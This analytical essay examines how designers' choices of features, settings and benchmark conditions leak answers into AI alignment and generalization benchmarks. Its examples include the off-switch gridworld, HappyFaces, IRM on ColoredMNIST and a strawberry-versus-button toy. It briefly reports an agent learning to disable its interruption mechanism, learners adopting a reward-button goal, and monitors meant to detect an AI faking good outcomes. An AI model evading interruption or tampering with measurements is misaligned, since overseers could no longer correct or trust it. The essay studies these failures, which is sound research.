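In the off-switch grid, the direct path to the goal crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of halting the agent until the episode ends. A button on a longer path disables this mechanism. The designers want an agent that ignores the button and accepts the risk of interruption. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy learner, took the direct path, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory of interruptible agents had predicted for such learners.

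Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code. Leike and colleagues made it record the move that was carried out instead of the move the agent chose. These differ when the mechanism halts the agent, because it replaces the chosen move, "left", with "up", which keeps the agent where it is. If Rainbow recorded "left", it would learn that going left from this cell often fails, and the direct path would look worse than it is. Recording "up" leaves its estimate for "left" unaffected.

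This looks like fair prior knowledge. People who install an off switch know when it overrides the machine, and they can log the executed action in any building, even without knowing where a button might be. The result is still narrower than "Rainbow tolerates interruption", because it holds for Rainbow with this way of logging actions. Pressing the button and ignoring it also differed by only 4 points on the graphs.

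Leike and colleagues presented the two agents as baselines and expected them to fail the specification problems, since neither agent has any mechanism for dealing with such problems. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, likewise call the failures unsurprising. They say the tuning served mainly to get the agents to maximise the reward they could see. The settings are still a reason for caution about later claims of success on the same grids. Three changes to these baselines, each only a line or two long, altered what an agent did or what the test measured, and readers know about them only because the experimenters reported them.

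### Faces with words on them

HappyFaces starts from a more ordinary problem, in which two things that always occurred together stop doing so. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this *model splintering* and gives the example of death. A stopped heart was once a reliable sign of death, but a police AI that still defined death that way would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

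Aligned AI's announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, describes pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so a classifier could fit the labels equally well using the word or the expression. An unlabelled set contains all four combinations of word and expression. The learner has to return two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, and both have to do well on a validation set with equal numbers of each combination. Aligned AI also withheld a test set.

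Asking for both classifiers prevents one kind of leakage, because a method built to favour expressions does badly on words. The announcement stresses that the trainers may have wanted a system that extracts text, in which case reading the expression is the mistake. Once the learner has both classifiers, it can show a person one picture in which the word and face conflict and ask what the label should be. The builders therefore gain nothing from knowing which concept is intended, though they still know that there are two concepts and what they are.

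### What 0.925 means

The *mix rate* is the share of pictures in the unlabelled set whose word and face conflict. A lower mix rate makes the task harder, because the learner sees fewer pictures that could separate the two concepts. Aligned AI proposed two measures of success. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of test pictures right. The other is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1.

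The announcement warns that a score of 0.75 requires little more than random behaviour. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Word and face agree in half of the validation pictures, and any classifier that has learned the labelled set gets those right. If it guesses on the other half, its accuracy is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

A learner that reads only the word and gives that answer for both tasks also averages 0.75, because it scores 1 on words and 0.5 on expressions.

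Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. If its classifiers made no mistakes on the pictures where word and face agree, 0.925 means they were right on 85% of the pictures where the two conflict, and 0.903 means about 81%. These results are good, but the raw scores make them look closer to perfect than they are.

### How DivDis gets two classifiers from one set of labels

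The announcement compared Aligned AI's methods with DivDis, an algorithm from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). DivDis trains a single network with several *heads*, each of which gives its own answer for every picture.

1. Every head learns to reproduce the labels on the labelled pictures.
2. On the unlabelled pictures, the training pushes the answers of each pair of heads towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about the other's.
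3. An optional term keeps each head's proportion of "yes" answers close to a figure that the designers set, so that no head simply says "yes" to everything.
4. The program picks out the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

Making the heads disagree as much as possible wouldn't be enough, because one head could reverse all of the other's answers on the unlabelled pictures while relying on the same feature.

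Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled landbird was on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis classified 82.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. The researchers normally had a person label 16 pictures to choose between DivDis's two heads, though sometimes one label was enough.

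This use of a person is fair, because people who train a real system can also look at a picture and say what they meant. Lee and colleagues describe another way to choose a head. They used pictures that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck, and a heat map showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. They knew the vehicle was the intended concept, so they could pick its head without new labels. This is fair too, but it works only because the digit and the vehicle occupy different parts of the picture. A heat map would be of little use for telling "strawberry" from "whatever makes User2 think of a strawberry", because it would highlight the same red patch for both.

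### Who decided that there were two?

Lee and colleagues used two heads by default, and HappyFaces requires exactly two classifiers. Outside a benchmark, nobody tells the designers how many concepts fit their labels. The strawberry example had six candidates, the intended concept and five listed rivals. If a learner with two heads finds two of the six perfectly, and every pair is equally likely, the intended concept is among them only a third of the time. Otherwise, even a person who answers every question correctly can only choose between two wrong concepts.

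A model can have more heads, but the person who chooses among them then has more work to do. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a simple task with points on a plane, and together the heads covered the range of straight lines that fit the labels.

A commenter under Aligned AI's announcement showed how useful it is just to know that there are four clusters. He suggested sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and using the labelled set to identify the two in which word and face agree. The other two can be assigned to "happy" and "sad" in two ways, which gives the two classifiers. He didn't expect this method to win, but added that if it did badly, that might be a sign that being prepared for every possible split takes more than two classifiers.

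### Knowing the mix rate in advance

The designers of these methods also make an assumption about how often the two concepts conflict. DivDis pushes its heads towards independence, which is right if word and face conflict in half the unlabelled pictures. At a mix rate of 10%, with smiles and frowns equally common, a correct reading of the word carries 0.53 bits of information about the expression, so DivDis's training penalises the correct pair of classifiers.

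Aligned AI entered two of its own methods, one of them a variant tuned for low mix rates. It scored methods only at mix rates from 0% to 30%, which leaves out the region around 50% where DivDis does best. Low mix rates matter because a system that notices an ambiguity after a handful of odd pictures is more useful than one that needs thousands. But the comparison is uneven, because the variant was tuned to the test conditions while DivDis was designed for different ones. Users of a real system couldn't easily do the same tuning, because counting how often the two concepts conflict would require the two classifiers they are trying to build.

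In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Aligned AI, measured how much this assumption matters. Their method, ACE, also trains two heads. It finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples only. The designers set a minimum for the mix rate, the share of examples on which the concepts conflict. The researchers compared two versions of ACE with DivDis and with D-BAT, which trains its heads to disagree on every unlabelled example. They varied the true mix rate from 10% to 100% across six datasets.

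| Method | Where it did best | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DivDis | mix rate of 50% | worse on either side |
| D-BAT | mix rate of 100% | worse as the mix rate fell |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% | mix rate of 10%, where it beat all the others | worse as the mix rate rose |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% | 50% and above, where it beat all the others | poor below 50% |

The ranking of the methods therefore depends on a number that the experimenters chose when they assembled the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures the same quantity as the share of examples on which a misleading concept agrees, rather than disagrees, with the true one. It also finds that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

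Daniels and colleagues tried to remove the need for this knowledge by estimating the mix rate. They ran ACE with a range of assumed minimums and looked for the highest one that didn't make its validation loss much worse. The signal was very strong on artificial images and moderate on realistic ones. But "much worse" requires a cut-off, and they acknowledge choosing theirs ad hoc, using the true mix rate and the test results. Until somebody tries the same cut-off on new datasets, the estimate relies partly on the mix rate it is supposed to find.

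They also used one version of ACE's formula for balanced datasets and another for unbalanced ones, and found that this choice had a large effect. In their celebrity photographs, one kind of conflict made up 49% of the examples and the other 1%. A user with only unlabelled pictures would have to guess which version to use.

ACE clearly improves on earlier methods in how its settings were chosen. Daniels and colleagues criticise those methods for choosing settings with labels from the target data, which the problem is supposed to rule out. Experiments would be needed to show how much such tuning can change a result. They chose ACE's settings by its combined loss on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. They did use the test labels to decide which head stood for which concept, but two heads can be matched in only two ways, and a real user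 could settle that with one question.

They then applied ACE to detecting measurement tampering, using two facts about the data. They told ACE to look for disagreement in only one direction because the AI only ever faked good outcomes, which designers of a real monitor could reasonably assume. They also used the version that assumes a minimum of 10%, and the actual rate of faked successes was about 10%, which those designers couldn't learn from their data. ACE beat DivDis on both datasets, but an existing method that looks for traces of failed tampering did better still.

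HappyFaces is not one of the six datasets, and Franklin and colleagues report no scores on it either. The only published results appear to be 0.925 and 0.903, and both come from the company that made the benchmark. This is thin evidence that a method can separate two unforeseen concepts.

### Cropping the picture

Another, blunter question under the announcement was what would stop people from cropping each picture and training one classifier on the upper part, with the face, and the other on the lower part, with the word. The makers replied that they would ask people not to cheat in that way, because it would use the participants' own implicit knowledge of what the features are.

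A cropped entry would pass most checks. It would do well on new pictures, and the held-back test set wouldn't expose it because the word is in the same place there. Comparing scores at mix rates of 0% and 30% could reveal it. At 0%, the unlabelled set contains no conflicts, so a method that learns from conflicts should score about 0.75, while a cropped entry would do as well as it does at 30%.

Milder versions would be harder to catch. A designer who has noticed that words and faces occupy different regions might pick a network that processes small patches of a picture separately, and regard this as ordinary engineering.

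One commenter agreed that implicit knowledge is cheating in a benchmark of general ability. But he said that if he were buying an alignment product from a startup, he would want it to have plenty of knowledge about the problem built in, as customers expect in safety engineering. Aligned AI accepted his point about engineering, but replied that HappyFaces is a toy model of automatically detecting and correcting *unexpected* splintering in a system that engineers with domain knowledge have already trained and continue to monitor. This reply satisfied the commenter.

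As with the button sealed behind glass, both sides can be right, because they have different target distributions in mind. Cropping suits a customer whose portraits all have the caption in the same place. But Aligned AI's claim concerns splits that the engineers failed to foresee. Cropping is leakage for that claim, because it requires knowing in advance which two features to separate. The two heads and the variant for low mix rates also need defending, because engineers who haven't foreseen a split don't know how many concepts it will involve or how often those concepts will conflict.

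## Experiments on leakage through feature choice

Cropping a HappyFaces picture would give the learner two concepts that somebody had already separated. A feature list can do the same thing less visibly, and the problem statement of one well-known method for learning what a person wants includes such a list.

### Learning only the weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to learn a task by watching an expert, because people often can't write down a reward function. Both of them could drive, for example, but they did not believe they could specify how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane. They assumed that the expert's reward in a situation *s* is a weighted sum:

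R*(s) = w* · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each φ is a feature with a value from 0 to 1, such as whether the car has just hit another. Each *w* is a positive or negative weight that represents how much the expert cares about that feature. The designer writes the features, so the learner has to find only *k* weights.

In a toy strawberry benchmark with two features, "strawberry on the pedestal" and "button pressed", the intended concept has the weights (1, 0) and the rival concept has (0, 1). If the designer deletes the second feature, the learner only has to find out whether the remaining weight is positive, and a few demonstrations would be enough for that.

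The method can work without finding the right weights. It adds up how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time, counting later steps slightly less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, any behaviour with the same totals earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The method repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert clearly outperforms every policy (rule for choosing actions) found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small lead over all the policies collected.

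Abbeel and Ng also tested how much a better feature list helps. They built grids of 128 by 128 cells, each with 64 square regions, and gave every region a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. One version of the learner had a feature for each region. Another had features only for the regions that carried a reward, about six on average, but was not told the sizes of the rewards. Across 20 grids, the second version learned from fewer demonstrations.

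One of their theorems indicates how large this advantage could be. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to *k* log(2*k*/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If δ is 5%, cutting the list from 64 features to six divides that number by about 15. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in the experiment even the 64-feature version came close to the expert after a few demonstrations.

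The 64-feature version also benefited from the designers' knowledge, because its feature squares had exactly the same borders as the reward regions. If the designers had shifted the squares by half a region in both directions, an isolated rewarded region would have covered a quarter of each of four squares. Even the weights with the smallest maximum error would then have been wrong by half the reward in every cell of those squares.

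Abbeel and Ng point out that a designer can avoid such mismatches by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, which allows the learner to represent any reward function. In their grid, this would take 65,536 features. By the same formula, the number of demonstrations sufficient for learning would be about 1,900 times the number for 64 features. The learner would also have no basis for generalizing from the cells it had seen to new ones. Some choice of features is therefore hard to avoid, and the designer's reasons for it matter.

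### What the driving features left out

In a second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from avoiding all collisions to hitting as many cars as possible. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The learned driving resembled the demonstration in all five styles.

Two of the styles are especially relevant to value learning. The car was in collision 6% of the time in both demonstrations, but in one the driver kept steering back onto the road to hit other cars, and in the other the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The learned weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first style and 0.009 for the second. This difference seems to reflect the distinction between hitting cars on purpose and not caring about them, although Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing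 about the weights.

But the researchers chose both the styles and the features, and every style was a preference about lanes and collisions. They also ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy for each style by inspection. Real designers could do the same by watching a car, but they would then be partly identifying the style themselves.

A driver might care about something that isn't on the feature list. Suppose the features don't distinguish cars from lorries, the two are equally common, and a demonstrator rams every car but steers round every lorry. A learner that rams every lorry and steers round every car can match the demonstrator's totals, and the algorithm's measure of success will show no error.

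Abbeel and Ng's analysis covers incomplete feature lists. They add a term ε(s) for the part of the reward that the features can't express, and show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest value of ε. The bound is reassuring only if the missing part is small, which it would not be if the demonstrator cared most about the type of vehicle.

In that example, the missing feature is part of what the teacher wants, so the learner fails and the designers have a reason to investigate. Leaving the button out of the strawberry test raises the score, so nobody has that reason to look for the fault. Both feature lists are incomplete, but only a designer who already knows the intended concept can tell which omissions will raise the score.

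### Kepler with two columns of numbers

Critics of artificial intelligence complained about hand-made inputs long before anyone proposed the strawberry test. One of their targets was BACON, a series of programs that discover scientific laws from data. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a version that looks for constancies and trends, and that rediscovered Kepler's third law, among others.

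For example, three imaginary planets at distances *D* of 1, 4 and 9 from their sun take times *P* of 1, 8 and 27 to orbit it. Distance and time rise together, so the program tries their ratio, *D/P*, which falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. Since *D* rises while *D/P* falls, it multiplies them and gets *D²/P*, which rises from 1 to 2 to 3. It then multiplies *D²/P* by *D/P* and gets *D³/P²*, which is 1 for all three planets and so satisfies Kepler's third law.

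In 1992, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that Kepler had no such table. In the sentences from their paper that Harkness transcribed in *Salient Sentence Summary*, they say that Kepler had many kinds of data, which he could have interpreted in many ways. They accused BACON's makers of inadvertent "20-20 hindsight".

If Kepler had 20 measured quantities and the law connected two of them, he had 190 pairs to consider. Someone who uses hindsight to give a program the right pair supplies log₂ 190, or about 7.6 bits, of information before the program starts. BACON.3 can discover and ignore irrelevant variables, so it might have found the law even with some extra columns. But it needs the relevant columns, and someone who includes one headed "distance from the sun" has already assumed that the planets go round the sun.

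### Two ways to write the same fact

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made a similar charge against the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies. SME takes two descriptions, each a set of statements, and pairs statements that use the same relation. It discards pairings that conflict and combines the rest into a few overall interpretations. It scores interpretations higher when they match whole systems of connected relations, and it can carry facts over from one description to the other as guesses.

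The critics argued that whoever writes these descriptions makes many somewhat arbitrary choices, and that SME's performance is highly sensitive to each of them. They concluded that people had written the published examples at least partly with the desired analogies in mind.

*Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) defends the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), but one of its examples supports part of the criticism of it. If one description contains "louder(Fred, Gina)" and the other "bigger(Bruno, Peewee)", SME finds no match, because the relations have different names. If the descriptions instead express the same facts by stating that Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's and that Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's, SME matches loudness with size. The paper uses this example to show that SME can be flexible, but it also shows that the person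 who writes the descriptions can decide whether SME finds the analogy.

Their reply to the charge of tailoring is that SME's inputs typically contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, that some of the inputs are large, and that other programs built some of them for independent purposes. The best example is PHINEAS, which uses SME to learn physics. PHINEAS received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water, but had no theory of heat. It searched a library of explained examples and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. It then matched pressure with temperature and proposed a new process, in effect heat flow. A separately developed simulator helped check whether the proposal explained the observations.

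The brick problem contained 88 relations, compared with 15 in a sample problem for Copycat, a program built by Hofstadter's group. This answers the complaint that SME works only on tiny descriptions with the relevant facts already selected. But a description with 88 relations can still be worded in the form that makes the right match possible, and the relation count doesn't measure how much that wording helped. An experimenter could measure that effect by randomly rewriting statements in equivalent forms and counting how many analogies SME still finds. PHINEAS also depended on a library that included liquid flow, and Forbus and colleagues concede that the way it searches that library is its least psychologically plausible part.

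Forbus and colleagues then made the same criticism of Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does aabbcc become?" Copycat builds much of its own description of the letters, using a table of concepts that may stand in for one another, such as "successor" and "predecessor". The designers set the strength of these links by hand, and Forbus and colleagues argue that little constrained their choices except the wish to make Copycat work well. Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, mentions a related potential criticism, that the designer writes Copycat's small working rules in advance. Copycat's designers had removed some of the help from the input, but they had built much of it into the program.

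*Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* calls the contest ill-founded, because SME models how people compare descriptions they already have, while Hofstadter's approach also covers how they form those descriptions. This verdict on the two theories is reasonable, and it helps settle when hand-made inputs are fair. Designers may supply two descriptions if they claim only that their program can match them, but if they claim it can discover an analogy, they have supplied part of the discovery. Forbus and colleagues accept this distinction. They deny ever saying that SME discovered the analogy between the atom and the solar system, since a discoverer would also have to think of the solar system.

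### Replacing the hand-chosen parts

A more direct way to measure how much designers have contributed is to replace their hand-chosen components and then change the task. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this for common components that people adapt to a particular domain and that affect what an agent tries to maximise and how it exchanges information with its environment. The researchers replaced these with more general components that adapt during learning. They then ran both versions on a separate set of continuous control problems, without retuning either, and found that the adaptive components made the agent more general.

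The ban on retuning matters because the designers could otherwise have used the new tasks to fix flaws in their old choices. The paper also points out that hand-chosen biases can make learning faster and better if people apply them carefully. If performance fell after these biases were removed, that would therefore not prove leakage, since the designers might have been able to justify the same biases in real use.

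The experiment is less informative about which concept an agent adopts. It compared how well the two agents learned their tasks, but in a strawberry toy, an agent can collect more reward by learning to press the button. An adaptive agent might learn this sooner in a new room, so anyone repeating the comparison with the strawberry test would also need to record the performance function.

Designers can also replace a hand-made feature list with features from a model that someone else trained on a large body of text or images. Such a model probably already represents strawberries, because people write about and photograph them. This knowledge comes from the public, not from the toy benchmark's designers. Using the model is fair if the builders of a real system could use it too.

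Builders reintroduce their knowledge when they decide which features to keep. If they ask a language model what matters for telling whether a strawberry is on the pedestal, the question reveals the intended concept. Asking it to list everything in the room is safer, but the model may have seen the test during training, and Yudkowsky's article states which concept is intended. A learner using the model's features might then favour the strawberry for a reason unrelated to User2's labels. A swap test, which makes the button press the intended concept and the strawberry the rival, could help detect this.

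### Removing features from the strawberry test

An *ablation* repeats an experiment with one part removed. A feature ablation of the strawberry test changes only the description that the learner receives and keeps the room, the labels and the learning method the same.

Suppose each of the 100 training cases has eight yes-or-no features. Three are "strawberry on the pedestal", "button pressed" and "peel on the floor", and the other five predict the labels poorly. As in the earlier vocabulary example, naming one of the eight features takes 3 bits, and a concept that doesn't explain User2's two slips on peel takes another 14.1 bits. Connecting words such as "or" add no bits. The learner adopts the concept with the fewest total bits as its goal. When the experimenters remove a feature, they replace it with random noise to keep the list at eight.

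| Features supplied | Cost of "strawberry" | Cost of "strawberry or peel" | Cost of "button pressed" | Goal adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight | 17.1 bits | 6 bits | 3 bits | button pressed |
| No button | 17.1 bits | 6 bits | not available | strawberry or peel |
| No peel | 17.1 bits | not available | 3 bits | button pressed |
| Neither button nor peel | 17.1 bits | not available | not available | strawberry |
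| All eight, plus 56 irrelevant ones | 20.1 bits | 12 bits | 6 bits | button pressed |

This learner adopts the intended concept only when both features are missing. Experimenters who removed only one feature from the full list in each test would never see this, and might wrongly conclude that neither omission mattered. They also need to test removing both features together.

Without the button feature, the learner's goal is "strawberry or peel", which it can satisfy by dropping a banana peel on the floor. The learner will appear to pass if the test room contains strawberries but no loose peel. The experimenters should therefore leave both loose peel and the button within reach, even when the description doesn't mention them.

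Other learners will behave differently, and their results can help explain why a learner passes. If a learner goes for the fruit even with the full feature list, missing features can't explain its success. It may have a defensible preference for objects over buttons, or its designers may have helped it in some other way. If it passes only when the button is missing from the list, it identified the fruit as the goal because the button was left out.

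A learner might instead pass when the list includes the peel and fail when it doesn't. This would suggest that it can separate what User2 wants from her mistakes, but needs to know what causes the mistakes to do this. Teachers of a real system could record the conditions under which people label things, so this kind of help may be fair. But they wouldn't know in advance to record the peel, so a fairer list would include everything on the floor.

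Adding irrelevant features tests whether a pass depends on the list being short. Abbeel and Ng's comparison suggests that a longer list usually makes learning harder, but it can have the opposite effect for the learner in the table. Each added feature slightly increases the penalty for naming any feature. Once the list exceeds about 18,000 features, the penalty for naming the peel is larger than the penalty for the two mistakes it explains, so the version without the button switches from "strawberry or peel" to plain "strawberry". Experimenters should try lists of several lengths, because adding irrelevant features can either produce a pass or prevent one.

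The feature on the original list that helps the learner most is "strawberry on the pedestal". The experimenters could replace it with "red", "cone-shaped" and "seeded", which together take 9 bits to name. With no button or peel on the list, and no shorter description that fits as well, the learner would adopt that combination and accept a plastic strawberry. If a learner rejects the plastic strawberry only when it has the ready-made feature, the designers identified the strawberry for the learner.

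Finally, the experimenters have to check that the learner can't reconstruct a removed feature from those that remain. For example, if its inputs still include its position and last movement, it can represent the button as "at the table and moved down" even after the button feature is removed.

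## Experiments on leakage through hyperparameter tuning

A learner with a complete feature list can represent both the fruit and the button, and its settings may then determine which one it adopts. If the builders choose those settings by looking at the final score, the learner can pass because of an answer it was never given. ColoredMNIST, a small image benchmark, is good for measuring this effect because it has one intended concept and one rival, and its training labels match the rival more closely.

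### A toy with the colours reversed

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made ColoredMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, preparing each picture in three steps.

1. Label the picture "0" if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and "1" if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is "1" and green if it is "0", but swap the colours in some of the pictures: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second, and 90% in the test environment.

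The intended concept is the digit's shape, which matches 75% of the labels in every environment. The rival concept is its colour, which matches 80% and 90% of the labels in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. A learner that uses colour will therefore score about 10% on the test and one that uses shape about 75%, so anyone who sees the score knows which concept the learner has adopted.

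Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization*, pools all the training pictures and minimises the average error. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, it got 87.4% of the training pictures right but only 17.1% of the test pictures.

ColoredMNIST's training data contains a clue to the intended feature, whereas the strawberry labels contained no evidence for the fruit over the button. The learner knows which environment each picture came from. Colour is more reliable in one environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to use this clue by keeping only the patterns that hold equally well in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cow photographs, of which 80% show green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The difference between countries suggests that pasture isn't part of what makes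 something a cow.

### One setting chooses the concept

IRM looks for a way of representing pictures that makes a single classifier the best one in every environment at once. Because this is hard to compute, Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment *e*, and Φ is the learner's output for a picture, a number whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the confidence. The multiplier *w* serves only to test whether making the learner slightly more or less confident would reduce the error. If it would in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the learner is penalised. A learner that reads colour always incurs the penalty, because it should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other. A learner that reads shape can avoid it by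 being 75% confident in both.

The hyperparameter λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the learner must use either colour alone or shape alone, and error is measured in the usual logarithmic way. Colour then gives the lower total until λ reaches about 20, above which shape does. Whoever sets λ therefore chooses which concept is learned, and accuracy on the training pictures can't guide that choice because it is always higher for colour.

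Hyperparameter tuning can leak the answer into a method that was never trained on it. As with the lucky strawberry learner, the builders need only train 20 versions and report the one that scores 65% on the reversed colours. They have then used the test labels to choose which version to report, although no test picture was in the training data. A choice among 20 versions can carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, and specifying whether to use shape or colour takes only one bit.

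### Three selection rules in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured what happens without this help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both also worked on IRM, built DomainBed, a testbed that runs nine algorithms on seven image datasets. In each run, an algorithm trains on several environments and is tested on one it hasn't seen. For every algorithm and test environment, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and compared three rules for choosing among the resulting models.

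The *training-environment rule* holds back a fifth of the pictures from each training environment and picks the version that does best on them. The *leave-one-out rule* trains each version on all but one training environment, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every training environment. It then picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training environments. The *oracle rule* picks the version that does best on pictures held back from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the oracle rule a valid way to run a benchmark. They limited it to 20 checks against the test environment and didn't use it to choose when to stop training. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

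| Selection rule | Ordinary training, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours | Ordinary training, average of three environments | IRM, average of three environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-environment | 10.0% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 30.0% | 65.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Averaging masks most of the effect because DomainBed uses each of ColoredMNIST's three environments as the test environment in turn. When the reversed environment is part of the training data, colour no longer reliably predicts the label, and both methods score about 72% or 73% under either the training-environment or the oracle rule.

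With the reversed colours as the test, IRM does no better than ordinary training unless someone looks at the test labels. The training-environment rule selects whatever fits the labels best, so it picks a colour-reader, which gets about 85% of the held-back pictures right, over a shape-reader, which gets only 75%. A learner that follows User2's labels prefers the button for the same reason. Leaving out one training environment doesn't help, because colour works well in both. It also leaves IRM with only one environment to train on, when it needs at least two to compare.

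Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew λ from a range between 0.1 and 100,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 12 of every 20 draws should exceed the value at which shape wins. A shortage of candidates therefore doesn't explain the failure. The oracle rule also helped ordinary training, but IRM was still 35 points ahead. IRM therefore contributes something, because it produces some models that use shape, which ordinary training rarely does, but it doesn't include a way of identifying them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

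Arjovsky and colleagues originally reported a score of 66.9% for IRM on the reversed colours, and only the oracle rule gives a score close to that. This doesn't prove that they used the same rule to choose their settings, since the two studies used different networks. In a separate experiment with artificial numerical data, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ using one of the three training environments, which any user of the method could do.

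Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that a benchmark could also add random noise to the scores, as Dwork and colleagues do, but noise large enough to hide the difference between 10% and 65% would make the score useless.

They did prevent a subtler leak. Their usual training procedure for photographs turns a random tenth of the pictures grey. On ColoredMNIST this would have encouraged models to ignore colour, so they switched it off, along with every other alteration of the pictures. They reasoned that the makers of an artificial dataset know in advance which features will carry over to the test.

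The choice of rule mattered much less on the other datasets. Across all seven datasets, the oracle rule raised scores by about two points. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it raised IRM's score from 84.4% to 84.6%. Toy value-learning benchmarks look more like ColoredMNIST, because their builders include a rival that fits the labels better and then break it in the test, so peeking is likely to have a large effect on their results. According to *PGrad* (2023), the training-environment rule has become the popular choice. It prevents this leakage, but on ColoredMNIST it selects models that follow the rival.

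### How long to train before adding the penalty

IRM and similar methods are hard to train from scratch, so most of their inventors recommend starting with a period of ordinary training. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) tested how much the length of this pretraining matters by running nine methods on ColoredMNIST with five penalty strengths and six pretraining lengths, from 0 to 250 passes through the data.

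Without pretraining, all nine methods failed at every penalty strength. Pretraining helped, but the best amount varied by method, and too much could reduce performance by more than 20%. In a related comparison, IRM scored 54.0% from a random start, not far above guessing, and 68.9% after the best amount of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues chose that amount using the test scores, and a user without those scores would have no obvious way to know when to stop pretraining.

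They also started six methods from a network that had already learned to read shape, because its training pictures contained no colour. They set the penalty to its strongest value and continued training on the coloured pictures. The networks drifted back towards reading colour. Even a method that starts with the right answer may therefore lose it, so when to stop training becomes another setting that builders can adjust.

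Zhang and colleagues' own method, Bonsai, gives the network a wider choice of features before any of these methods start. It trains in rounds, each of which must do well both on the examples that earlier rounds got wrong and on those they got right. A final network then learns to reproduce the answers from every round. When Zhang and colleagues froze these features, six methods scored between 68.4% and 70.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour. The features alone weren't enough, since ordinary training on the same frozen features scored only 35.6%.

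For these scores, too, they chose the settings by "peeking at the test set performance". They argue that ColoredMNIST is too small to avoid this easily, and that peeking favours the approach they were competing against. This is a good defence of the comparison, since they chose from 25 combinations of penalty strength and pretraining length for the methods with ordinary pretraining, but from only five penalty strengths for those using Bonsai. But a score of 70% still isn't evidence that someone without the test labels could find a version that classifies by shape.

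Repeated selection on one benchmark can also reward an assumption that holds only there. Some methods look for the second-easiest pattern in the data because they assume the easiest one is misleading. One of them, PI, scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST. Zhang and colleagues then changed the noise so that shape predicted the training labels better than colour did. PI's score fell to 51.0%, while the six methods using frozen Bonsai features scored between 71.9% and 84.0%. Shape was still the intended concept, but it was no longer the second-easiest pattern. Researchers who kept whatever scored best on the original ColoredMNIST could have adopted PI's assumption without noticing.

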